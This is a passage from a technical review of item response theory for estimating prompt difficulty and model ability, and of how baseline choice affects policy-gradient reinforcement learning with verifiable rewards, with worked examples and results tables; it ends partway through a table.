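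The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged. In the two-parameter model, we can also stretch the scale if we shrink the discriminations to match. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Takayama and Shimizu, for example, give a chosen set of models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A difficulty of 1 can be interpreted only relative to such a convention, and two separate fits can give the same prompt different values.

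### IRT in model evaluation

Most uses of IRT for language models are in evaluation, where researchers estimate item difficulties in order to estimate the models' abilities. The main attraction is that well-chosen items give more information about ability than badly chosen ones. In the Rasch model, the information from an answer is proportional to p(1−p), the variance of a binary reward. One item that a model solves half the time therefore gives about as much information as 25 items that it solves 99% of the time. In the two-parameter model the information is a²·p(1−p), so items with higher discrimination, a, give more information at the same p.

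Takayama and Shimizu review several methods that use this. tinyBenchmarks estimates a model's score on a full benchmark from a small selection of its questions. Metabench fitted IRT models to the records of more than 5,000 language models and picked out the most informative questions from six benchmarks. ATLAS chooses questions adaptively, based on how much each would reveal about the model being tested, and needs far fewer of them to estimate its ability precisely.

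*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports similar savings on eight safety benchmarks. It uses the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions, and predicts a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions. The same method also detected when a provider had changed a model without announcing it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and built smaller benchmarks from selected items, which agreed better with human preferences.

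IRT can also put models on one scale when they were given different tests. Takayama and Shimizu combined results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from two public leaderboards. They fitted each subject separately and linked the two sets of results through 22 models that appeared on both leaderboards. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares IRT with simple averages on tables with many missing results, where averages can mislead if some models were given harder items than others. However, its test data outside language tasks came from a two-parameter model, so IRT had the advantage of matching how the data were generated.

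*Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, notes that two models with the same accuracy can receive different IRT abilities if they fail on items with different discriminations. This can't happen in the Rasch model when both models answered the same items, because the estimated ability then depends only on the number of correct answers.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) is closer to what a trainer needs. It fits a Rasch model to AI agents' results on a set of tasks, then uses the resulting difficulties to train a predictor that needs no attempts at a new task. The Rasch model fits the observed results well, with an AUC of 0.937, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure 93.7% of the time. This AUC covers the same results used to fit the model, so it doesn't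 show how well the difficulties would predict a new agent's success.

### Difficulties from thousands of models

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of training with difficulty estimates from a population of models. It examines whether training a model on easy problems improves its performance on hard ones, and vice versa. Earlier studies had given conflicting answers, and most had used human judgements of difficulty.

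Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty without running any models, using existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They used six datasets covering school science, maths, general knowledge and reasoning, each answered by between 4,354 and 5,870 models. They fitted a Rasch model to each dataset and sorted its questions into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. As a check, they tested Qwen3 models, which were not included in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest, so the order of the bins also held for these newer models.

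The difficulties agreed poorly with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The strongest rank correlation was 0.56, with answer length on the competition problems in MATH. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but −0.08 on MATH. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier, with a correlation of −0.28. A curriculum based on human labels would therefore put many problems in the wrong order for a language model.

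Some of this disagreement may come from faulty questions. If thousands of models fail a question, its listed answer may be wrong. Takayama and Shimizu mention work by Land and Bikel that uses IRT to find such errors.

Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test bins grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions. Transfer varied between datasets. There was almost none on the ARC science questions, and on GSM8K it was moderate for Qwen models but not for Llama models.

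These results suggest that a training set should span a range of difficulties, but they don't establish this for reinforcement learning. The models learned to imitate given answers, whereas RLVR strengthens answers that the model already produces. Kordi and colleagues cite a study by Pikus and colleagues in which GRPO did best on the hardest examples. The bins were also small, and weak transfer is less surprising after so little training. The smallest dataset has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, which gives roughly 50 updates over five passes.

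### Predicting the current policy's success

IRT is useful to a trainer because it separates the prompts' fixed difficulties from the current policy's changing ability. The difficulties can be measured once, like reference pass rates. The ability is a single number that applies to all prompts, and ordinary training results are enough to estimate it. A batch of 256 prompts with eight rollouts each gives 2,048 results. If the difficulties are accurate and p(1−p) averages 0.15, the standard error of the ability is about 0.06. The formula σ(θ − b) then predicts the current success probability on every prompt in the pool, including prompts the model has never tried.

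Lalor and Yu (2020) proposed a curriculum of this kind in *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation*, before RLVR existed. Meng and colleagues later developed it with larger models, using an "artificial crowd" of pretrained language models fine-tuned for different lengths of time to vary their abilities. The crowd labelled all the training examples. They then fitted a Rasch model to the crowd's right and wrong answers to estimate each example's difficulty.

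Before each pass through the data, the model in training answers 1,000 randomly chosen examples, and the trainer uses the answers to estimate its ability, θ. The model then trains only on examples whose difficulty, b, is at most θ, which it should get right at least half the time. If the estimate stops rising for two passes, the trainer adds 0.1 to it to let in harder examples.

Meng and colleagues tested three small models, with 86 to 220 million parameters, on six language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

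| Model | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, IRT curriculum | Minutes, ordinary training | Minutes, IRT curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 179 | 97 |
| T5 | 87.4% | 88.3% | 372 | 193 |
| GPT-2 | 82.8% | 83.7% | 230 | 124 |

Accuracy rose by about one point and training time fell by almost half. Meng and colleagues treat the crowd's work as a one-time computation that later runs can share. The selection rule would also need to change for RLVR. A model still learns something from labelled examples it already gets right, but a prompt far below its ability produces mostly uniform groups in GRPO. An RLVR trainer would look for prompts whose difficulty b is close to the model's ability θ.

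*ZPD Detector* (2026) also selects training data by comparing ability with difficulty. But it sets the difficulty parameter b by rescaling a separate difficulty score to a chosen range, so the predicted probabilities depend partly on that choice. A population of models would supply the spacing between item difficulties as well as their order.

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) tested IRT difficulties in reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to a table of models and prompts, used its predictions as starting estimates for each prompt, and then updated those estimates with training results. They wanted to avoid wasting the first steps of a run, when a method like MoPPS has no data on any prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 problems for 60 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt.

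With the IRT estimates, 12.5% of groups in the first ten steps were uniform, compared with 37.9% under random selection and 20.4% when every prompt started with the same estimate. Starting estimates from a single external model did almost as well, at 13.8%. The IRT version also had the highest MATH500 accuracy of these four, 59.3% compared with 52.8–56.1%, but each figure averages only three runs. One of the other methods scored from 45.2% to 61.2% over 16 runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

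Sha and colleagues also checked the starting estimates against pass rates from 32 rollouts per prompt. The IRT estimates had a rank correlation of 0.76 over all 250 problems, but only 0.45 among the 76 that were likely to produce mixed groups. IRT was good at telling very easy problems from very hard ones and much less good at ordering the problems in between, which are the ones a trainer has to choose from. (Any estimate would have a lower correlation within so narrow a range, and the external model's fell from 0.62 to 0.38.)

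The IRT formula can also help adjust a prompt's difficulty. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) introduces SEELE, which gives the model part of a solution as a hint, much as POPE does. SEELE predicts how rollout accuracy will change with the length of the hint, using a three-parameter IRT model that includes a chance of guessing correctly. It holds the model's ability fixed and assumes that the difficulty, b, falls linearly as the hint gets longer. The trainer fits the curve to accuracy measured at a few hint lengths, then uses it to estimate how long a hint the model needs.

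### FADE: learning ability and difficulty during the run

*FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to *Don't Let Gains FADE*, presents the most developed version for RLVR. It starts from a weakness of trackers such as SPO and MoPPS, which follow each prompt separately. Between two visits to a prompt, the model's general ability can change a lot, while the gap in difficulty between two similar problems hardly changes, so no single rate of forgetting suits both.

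FADE stores the two quantities separately. The predicted log-odds of success on a prompt are

z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + z₃₂θ₃₂ − b.

The θs are the current policy's abilities in 32 skills. The zs describe how much the prompt draws on each skill, and FADE computes them once from the prompt's text. After each batch, FADE updates the abilities quickly and the difficulties of that batch's prompts slowly.

In a simplified case with two skills, algebra and geometry, a prompt has z = (0.2, 1.0) and b = 0.5. If the model's abilities are 0.5 and −0.8, the log-odds are 0.1 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.2, which gives a success probability of 0.23. Later, results on other prompts show that the abilities have risen to 1.5 and −0.3. The log-odds become 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the predicted success probability rises to 0.38 without any rollouts on this prompt.

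The trainer uses these predictions to find prompts likely to produce mixed groups, and gives a bonus to prompts whose success probability is uncertain. Duncun and colleagues compared the predictions with pass rates from eight fresh rollouts while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DPS and CDAS in the table are two other trackers that follow each prompt separately.

| Estimate | Mean squared error | Rank correlation | Extra GPU hours |
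|---|---|---|---|
| Eight new rollouts per prompt | 0.073 | 0.95 | 42.8 |
| SPO | 0.127 | 0.78 | 28.4 |
| CDAS | 0.153 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| DPS | 0.164 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| FADE | 0.118 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

FADE was more accurate than SPO and used a tiny fraction of the compute. The rank correlations are safer to rely on here than the errors, which look too large. Two sets of eight rollouts from the same policy should have a mean squared difference of at most 0.0625, but the table lists 0.073 for new rollouts.

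Better predictions also led to better models. Duncun and colleagues put FADE into four existing methods for choosing prompts or allocating rollouts, and left the rest of each method unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | With its own estimate | With the best rival estimate tested | With FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO's filter | 38.8% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
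| PCL, a learned curriculum | 35.0% | 36.7% | 37.9% |
| GRESO | 39.1% | 40.1% | 41.2% |
| GVM, which varies the group size | 42.7% | 44.0% | 45.5% |

FADE beat the best competing method by 0.9 to 1.5 points, but the setting favored it. The runs had 450 steps of 256 prompts, drawn from 150,000 problems, so most prompts came up once or not at all and a separate tracker had almost no history to use. FADE's advantage would probably shrink on a smaller dataset, such as the 17,000 problems that SPO used.

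FADE's rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 without the difficulty term, and to 0.65 without the shared skills. Assigning the skills to prompts at random gave 0.66, about the same as having no skills. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning which prompts resemble each other.

FADE's respondents are successive versions of one model in one training run, not a population in the usual sense, so its difficulties might not suit a different model. FADE supports separating ability from difficulty, but it leaves open whether answers from many unrelated models would give better values of b.

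### Too few models and too many relatives

A human exam may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, but language model evaluations often have many questions and few models, which makes the difficulty estimates uncertain. Even if we knew every model's ability exactly, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty estimated from N models would be at least 2/√N. With 20 models, this minimum is 0.45, and an error of that size would change a true success probability of 0.50 into a prediction of 0.39 or 0.61. With the 4,354 models in Kordi and colleagues' smallest sample, the minimum is 0.03.

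One answer from each of 20 well-matched models therefore estimates b about as precisely as 20 rollouts estimate one policy's log-odds of success. Using a population saves rollouts only if the answers already exist or many training runs share them. Leaderboards provide models' answers to test questions, but a developer with a new set of training prompts would have to collect them.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four fitting tools across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster tools could give unreliable difficulty estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed, for example when they formed clusters of weak and strong models.

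Takayama and Shimizu's partial remedy is to get more information from each model. On a multiple-choice question, they use the probability a model assigns to the correct option as a fractional response between 0 and 1, instead of marking the answer right or wrong. Two models that give the correct option 0.45 and 0.05 might both answer wrongly, but the fractions show which was closer. In their simulations, which started with 100 models with binary responses, adding 50 models with fractional responses improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with binary responses.

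The remedy is harder to apply to reasoning problems. When a model reasons before it answers, a trainer can't read off a single probability for the correct answer. The trainer can use a pass rate instead, and Takayama and Shimizu's method accepts such counts, but each one requires several rollouts. Sampling one model repeatedly also measures only that model more precisely, without showing how other models would do.

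Fractional and right-or-wrong scores may not be interchangeable. For the 22 models on both leaderboards, right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates than fractional ones. Much of the gap seems to arise because a model can choose the right option while giving it a probability well below 1.

Large samples have a different weakness, since many of the models are related. Public leaderboards include many fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, and versions of the same base model tend to make the same mistakes. If a sample held ten families of 100 near-copies each, its 1,000 answers to an item would provide little more information than ten answers. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their standard errors assume the models are independent, which related models are not. In one MMLU subject, they found that models derived from Mistral formed a separate band when plotted by ability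 and average probability.

*Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) shows how little variety one model can produce. It compared college students with test takers simulated by six AI models. The students' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.98, while the figure for the simulated test takers ranged from 0.29 to 0.58, depending on the model. Meng and colleagues combined models with different architectures, partly to get more varied answers. A developer could also count each family of models once, but the sample would be much smaller.

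### When one ability is not enough

Suppose model A solves 90% of algebra problems and 10% of geometry problems, and model B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 50%. A Rasch model fitted to these two gives them the same ability and, on average, gives every problem the same difficulty, so it predicts a success probability of 0.5 everywhere, although the true values are 0.9 and 0.1. Adding a discrimination parameter a doesn't help, because a is positive, so the model with the higher ability must still do better on every item.

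Real models show milder versions of this. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares the Rasch model with statistical models that allow for more than one ability, and finds evidence of two distinct planning abilities. Takayama and Shimizu looked for a single dominant pattern in the MMLU results. In high school psychology, the largest component explained 64% of the variation between models and was nearly 13 times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, the largest component explained only 26% and was 1.7 times as large as the next.

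The result for algebra is a concern because maths is the main subject of RLVR, but it may not carry over. The models tested had to choose an option without working through the problem, and many of them may have been close to guessing on hard maths questions.

The usual reply is to give each model several abilities, as FADE does with its 32 skills. Duncun and colleagues found that algebra improved steeply in the first 150 training steps while geometry lagged, and a single ability could not represent that difference. But their main ablations don't include a version with one ability, so we can't tell how much the extra skills improve on a plain Rasch model.

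Adding abilities to the formula may improve its predictions, but it also weakens the original case for a population, because the prompts no longer have one order of difficulty for all models. If prompts draw on different skills, a geometry problem can be harder than an algebra problem for one model and easier for another, whatever the problems' values of b.

### Whether difficulty depends on the sample

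If the Rasch model were exactly right, any sample of models would give the same differences in difficulty between prompts, apart from noise. This is the strongest reason to call b a property of the prompt. When the Rasch model is only roughly right, those differences depend on the sample. In the algebra and geometry example, a population with more models like A would make the geometry problems look harder.

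Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make this objection to IRT in general in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, saying that its parameters "strongly depend on the employed population of systems and benchmarks". They add that the population keeps changing as new models replace old ones. Kordi and colleagues also accept that the difficulties could change as models' abilities change. Their Qwen3 check offers some reassurance, but it covered the average accuracy of whole bins, not the order of individual questions.

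Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to measure difficulty without a population of models. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and volume of work. A language model used the rubrics to rate each demand of 16,108 questions from 0 to 5 or above. The researchers then estimated the matching abilities of 15 language models from those models' answers. They expect a system to fail when a question makes a high demand on a scale where the system's ability is low, even if its other abilities are more than sufficient.

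These ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on text embeddings or fine-tuned models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. They also stay the same when stronger models appear. A trainer could use them to rate a new prompt on several kinds of difficulty without a table of other models' answers.

The rubrics come from human ideas about what makes a task demanding, and Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty often fail to match what is hard for language models. The two findings are compatible, because a predictor can learn from each model's results how much each demand affects that model's performance. But this ties the prediction to a particular model again, and the estimates of that model's abilities would still need regular updates during training.

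## Whether the choice matters for baselines

A trainer could use any of four numbers as the baseline for the invented geometry prompt: the success probability of the current policy (0.40), the reference policy (0.10) or the external model (0.85), or the optimal value that A*-PO would store (0.25). All four lead to the same average update in some training methods but to different final models in others, depending mostly on which policy generated the answers.

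### Why the average update stays the same

Suppose the current policy generates the answers, and let b be any number that doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. Its contribution to the average update is −b times the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x). That average is

Σ π_θ(y|x) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) = Σ ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇ Σ π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers and the first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π/π.

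Han and Hu (2026) state in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt, and even on other rollouts, as long as it is independent of the answer in question given the prompt. A stored reference pass rate meets this condition, as do an external model's pass rate, an optimal value and a prediction from item response theory.

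GRPO's group mean doesn't meet it, because the mean includes the answer's own reward. The harm is slight. Let b_i be the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts, which is a legitimate baseline. Then

r_i − b_i = G/(G−1) · ( r_i − group mean ).

With eight rollouts, using the group mean as the baseline shrinks the average update to 7/8 of its proper size. The factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) derives the same factor and notes that the result doesn't extend to advantages divided by the group's standard deviation.

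### How the baseline changes the noise

The choice of policy still affects how much individual updates scatter around their average. Imagine a model with only two possible answers to the geometry prompt, one correct and one incorrect, and a single weight θ that sets the success probability, p = σ(θ). The gradient of log π is then 1 − p for the correct answer and −p for the incorrect one. At p = 0.4, a rollout gives one of two gradient estimates:

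correct (probability 0.4): (1 − b) · 0.6

incorrect (probability 0.6): (0 − b) · (−0.4) = 0.4b

The gradient estimate from one rollout has mean 0.24(1 − b) + 0.24b = 0.24 for every baseline b. Its variance is 0.24 · (0.6 − b)², which is 0.0096 when b is the current policy's success rate of 0.40 and 0.060 when b is the reference policy's 0.10. A trainer using the reference policy's success rate would need about six times as many rollouts to estimate the gradient equally precisely.

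The variance is lowest, at zero, when b = 0.6, not when b equals the expected reward of 0.4. The value function (the current policy's expected reward) only approximately minimises variance, though it is often described as the baseline that does so. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *ABC* that it may not reduce variance at all. In the two-answer model at p = 0.9, for example, the variance is 0.058 with the value function as the baseline and 0.0009 with no baseline.

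The baseline that does minimise variance is an average of the rewards weighted by gradient size,

b* = E[ r · ‖∇ log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇ log π‖² ].

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives this formula for long language model answers. The formula gives the expected reward when correct and incorrect answers have gradients of the same average squared size. With only two answers, that can't happen unless p = 0.5, since the rarer answer always has the larger gradient. A language model spreads its probability over a vast number of answers, each rare, so this imbalance should mostly disappear, but answer length can create another. Han and Hu note that the squared gradient grows with the length of an answer and that length tends to correlate with reward, so the expected reward may be far from the best baseline.

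The table compares the candidates at p = 0.4. Its last two columns give the average squared size of one rollout's gradient estimate, scaled so that correct answers have a squared gradient of 1. The mean gradient is the same for every row within a column, so a smaller number means less noise.

| Baseline | b | Two answers: variance | Many answers, equal gradients | Many answers, squared gradient of incorrect ones doubled |
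|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.086 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Optimal value, β = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Current policy | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| External model | 0.85 | 0.015 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Optimal value, β = 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.038 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

With equal gradients, the noise is p(1−p) + (b − p)², where p is the current policy's success probability and b is the baseline. The noise is therefore lowest when b = p, and any other baseline adds its squared error. *V₀.₅* (2026) proves a more general bound on the gradient's variance in terms of the baseline's mean squared error.

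Squared error can also be used to compare these baselines with a noisy estimate of the current policy's success rate. The mean of seven other rollouts has an expected squared error of 0.24/7 ≈ 0.034, compared with about 0.023 for the stored 0.25 and 0.09 for the reference policy's 0.10. A success rate from a different policy can therefore be more accurate than a small sample from the current one, though this advantage disappears as groups grow. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO with large groups behaves like an ideal algorithm that knows the current policy's expected reward.

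If incorrect answers have twice the squared gradient, perhaps because they are longer, the best baseline falls to 0.25. The success rates of the reference policy (0.10) and the current policy (0.40) are equally far from 0.25, so using either as the baseline gives equally noisy gradient estimates. The external model's success rate and the optimal value at β = 0.001 are worse than no baseline in both of the last two columns. For a prompt that the current policy solves 40% of the time, a baseline that is far too high adds more noise than one that is somewhat too low.

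### When equal noise leads to different policies

The mean and variance of the update don't fully determine where training ends. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to choose among three answers with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes when the policy samples a rare answer. Baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline gave gradients with the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best answer, but some with the lower one settled on the second best.

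A baseline below 0.7 gives the second-best answer a positive advantage. Each time the policy samples that answer, the answer becomes more likely, so the policy samples it more often and may never get back to the best one. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour and prove that even the minimum-variance baseline can cause it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the value function as the baseline can prevent it, and suggests that preventing it may matter more than reducing noise.

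With ordinary policy gradients, the difference may be only temporary. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) proves that when a model chooses among finitely many answers with fixed rewards, training reaches the best answer with or without a value baseline. With a baseline, eventually every sample makes the best answer more likely, while without one, some samples keep making it less likely as long as an inferior answer earns a positive reward.

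None of this gives much reason to prefer one policy's success probability over another's as the baseline in RLVR. Incorrect answers all earn 0, so any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 gives them a negative advantage and correct answers a positive one. Chung and colleagues show that, in the two-answer case, every sample then moves the policy toward the correct answer. They found failures only with baselines outside that range. With a baseline of −1, 5% to 22% of runs settled on the wrong answer, depending on the step size. The same failure could occur where rewards allow partial credit, for example for passing 70% of a program's tests.

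### When an older policy generates the answers

The proof that baselines cancel assumes the answers are sampled from the policy being updated. If an older behaviour policy μ generated them, the average of ∇ log π_θ over those answers is generally not zero, so the baseline contributes to the average update.

Importance weights can restore the cancellation. The trainer multiplies each answer's update by π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x), which corrects for how much more or less often the current policy would give that answer than the policy that sampled it. But the ratio for a long answer is a product of thousands of token ratios and can vary by orders of magnitude. Trainers therefore cap or clip the ratios, and Han and Hu show that the baseline then affects the average update again.

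The choice of baseline has a tiny effect when the lag is small. In the two-answer model, if the behaviour policy's success probability is 0.4, the current policy's is 0.5, and the ratios are capped at 1.2, then the average update is 0.24 + 0.01b, where b is the baseline. This is 0.241 with the reference policy's baseline and 0.244 with the behaviour policy's. The uncapped value is 0.25, so most of the error comes from the cap.

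Leaving out the importance weights makes the baseline much more important. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the update (r − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) with answers from a fixed behaviour policy and no importance weights or KL penalty. They prove that the final policy depends on b, and that the critical value of b is the behaviour policy's expected reward. If b is below this value, the final policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy and can keep several different answers. If b is at or above it, the policy generally collapses onto a single answer.

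Suppose the behaviour policy gives one correct answer to the geometry prompt with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and incorrect answers the rest of the time. The two correct answers might be different derivations of the same result. Their formula for the final policy gives the following.

| Baseline | Final probability of the commoner correct answer | Final probability of the rarer one |
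|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

The success probability reaches 1 in every row, so on this prompt alone the choice seems harmless. But the choice affects how many ways of solving it remain. Arnal and colleagues expect the loss of variety to hurt a language model, which has to handle many other prompts with the same weights.

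Their experiments support this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and replaced the behaviour policy only every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the group mean as the baseline eventually collapsed, while a baseline 0.1 lower kept training stable. Because the rewards were 1 and −1, this difference corresponds to only 0.05 in success probability. Accuracy tended to improve as the baseline approached the group mean from below, so lowering it much further would have slowed learning. Ordinary GRPO training may not have the same problem. A lag of 250 steps is much longer than the 4 or 16 updates per batch in HTPO and DAPO, and the runs collapsed only at the very end.

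If a model improves during training, its reference pass rates are below the behaviour policy's success probability, which is safe for a baseline. A stronger external model's pass rates would usually be above that probability, which is dangerous. This is a prediction from the theory of Arnal and colleagues, who shifted the group mean and didn't test either alternative.

### When the KL penalty fixes the baseline

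A KL penalty provides another way to reach the optimal policy from old answers. Under that policy, every answer's reward minus its penalty equals the optimal value V*. If the baseline is also V*, every advantage is zero and training stops there, even on old answers. With any other baseline b, every answer has an advantage of V* − b, so training on old answers keeps moving the model away from the optimal policy.

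The consequences of the choice are easy to calculate for a squared-error loss such as A*-PO's, because the baseline sets the target for each answer. The invented prompt has a reference success probability of 0.10, and with β = 0.5 the optimal policy succeeds with probability 0.45. The table gives the success probability at which training settles in the two-answer model.

| Source of the answers | Baseline 0.247 (optimal value) | Baseline 0.10 (reference pass rate) |
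|---|---|---|
| Current policy, resampled throughout | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Reference policy, fixed dataset | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Fixed dataset, half correct and half incorrect | 0.45 | 0.46 |

With the baseline at 0.10, the target probabilities of success and failure are 0.61 and 0.74, which sum to more than one. Training cannot meet both targets, so the result depends on how often each kind of answer appears in the data. Training on fresh answers from the current policy removes the problem because the baseline cancels again.

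Cao and colleagues show that a trainer can avoid estimating V* in advance. The baseline can instead be the average score (reward minus penalty) of the behaviour policy's answers to the prompt, recomputed as the model changes. At the optimal policy, all those answers score V*, so their average is V* too. The resulting update is the same as minimising the variance of the scores within each prompt, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change that variance. This baseline differs from the behaviour policy's pass rate because it includes the penalty.

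The guarantee for this method depends on a demanding condition, which is that the behaviour policy's answers cover those of every policy that training might choose. Otherwise, the model could move towards answers that appear rarely or never in the data, with little or no evidence about their rewards.

Lowering the baseline by a constant δ relaxes that condition. The update splits into two parts:

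( score − (b − δ) ) · ∇ log π_θ = ( score − b ) · ∇ log π_θ + δ · ∇ log π_θ.

The second part makes all the behaviour policy's answers, right or wrong, more likely, which keeps the model close to the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also interprets a lowered baseline as ordinary reinforcement learning plus imitation of an older policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds a related effect with truncated importance ratios, where a negative baseline acts like a soft KL penalty.

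Cao and colleagues connect the shift to pessimism, the principle of assuming the worst where data are scarce, which comes from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. They prove that, under some technical conditions, lowering the baseline is equivalent to training against the least favourable estimate of the reward that still fits the data. The data then need to cover only the policy one wants to match or beat. In their proof, the shift shrinks as 1/√n for n prompts, so with many prompts the baseline is close to its unshifted value.

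### Whether group-relative advantages are biased

GRPO's baseline comes from the policy that generated the answers, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that it is flawed for a different reason. They observe that only groups with both correct and incorrect answers produce an update. On average, the pass rate of these groups overestimates a prompt's success probability p when p is below 0.5 and underestimates it when p is above 0.5.

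For the invented prompt at the start of training, p = 0.1 and G = 8. A group with no correct answers has a pass rate of 0 and occurs 43% of the time. Setting those groups aside leaves an average pass rate of

( p − p⁸ ) / ( 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸ ) ≈ 0.1 / 0.57 ≈ 0.176.

Every mixed group has a pass rate of at least one in eight, so it overstates a success probability of 0.10. The bias is small near the middle of the range. At a success probability of 0.4, mixed groups have an average pass rate of 0.406.

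Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts receive too little credit and incorrect answers to easy prompts too little penalty, so the model learns too little from hard prompts. They also say that their result covers only mixed groups and that the group mean is unbiased over all groups. The bias that matters for training is the bias in the average update over all groups, including uniform groups, which contribute zero.

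We can check this for p = 0.1 by following correct and incorrect rollouts separately.

| | Correct rollout | Incorrect rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage with the true success probability as baseline | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| Average advantage in mixed groups | 0.788 | −0.168 |
| Share of these rollouts in mixed groups | almost 100% | 52% |
| Average advantage over all groups | 0.788 | −0.088 |

In mixed groups, incorrect answers receive too large a penalty, but 48% of incorrect answers fall in uniform groups and receive none, and the two errors offset each other. Over all groups, the average advantages of correct and incorrect answers are both exactly 7/8 of their true values. This factor of (G−1)/G also applies to easy and medium prompts, so it doesn't shift learning from hard prompts to easy ones. The advantage estimate is biased, but the average update has the right direction.

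This holds for GRPO without division by the standard deviation and with fresh answers. It also holds, apart from scale, for DAPO's dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and draws new prompts. The average update is larger because mixed groups fill the whole batch. A hard prompt passes the filter less often but counts for more when it does, and these effects cancel. They would not cancel if the trainer kept sampling the same prompt until its group was mixed. Each prompt would then contribute one mixed group, and a prompt at p = 0.1 would have about 1.7 times the weight of one at p = 0.5, relative to the true gradient.

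### What the proposed correction does

The correction that Yang and colleagues propose, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), nevertheless improves results. It keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy across batches and compares each group's pass rate with it. A prompt counts as hard if its group's pass rate is below C. For hard prompts, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of correct answers by λ·e^m and those of incorrect answers by λ·e^(−m), where λ is a constant and m is the distance between the pass rate and C. For easy prompts, it swaps the two factors.

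Suppose C = 0.5, λ = 1 and one rollout in eight is correct. Then m = 0.375. The correct answer's advantage rises from 0.875 to 1.27, and each incorrect answer's advantage shrinks from −0.125 to −0.086. The gap between them grows from 1 to 1.36. Lowering the baseline from 0.125 to 0.063 and multiplying the whole update by 1.36 would give the same advantages.

Averaged over all possible groups of eight, these settings raise a prompt's weight by 29% at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, but by only 1% at p = 0.5. HA-DW moves the advantages in mixed groups in the direction that Yang and colleagues intend, but uniform groups still contribute nothing, so the two kinds of group no longer balance. In the average update, the correction weights prompts by difficulty, favouring those far from C.

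Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO and trained three models with each. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | With HA-DW | GSPO | With HA-DW | DAPO | With HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
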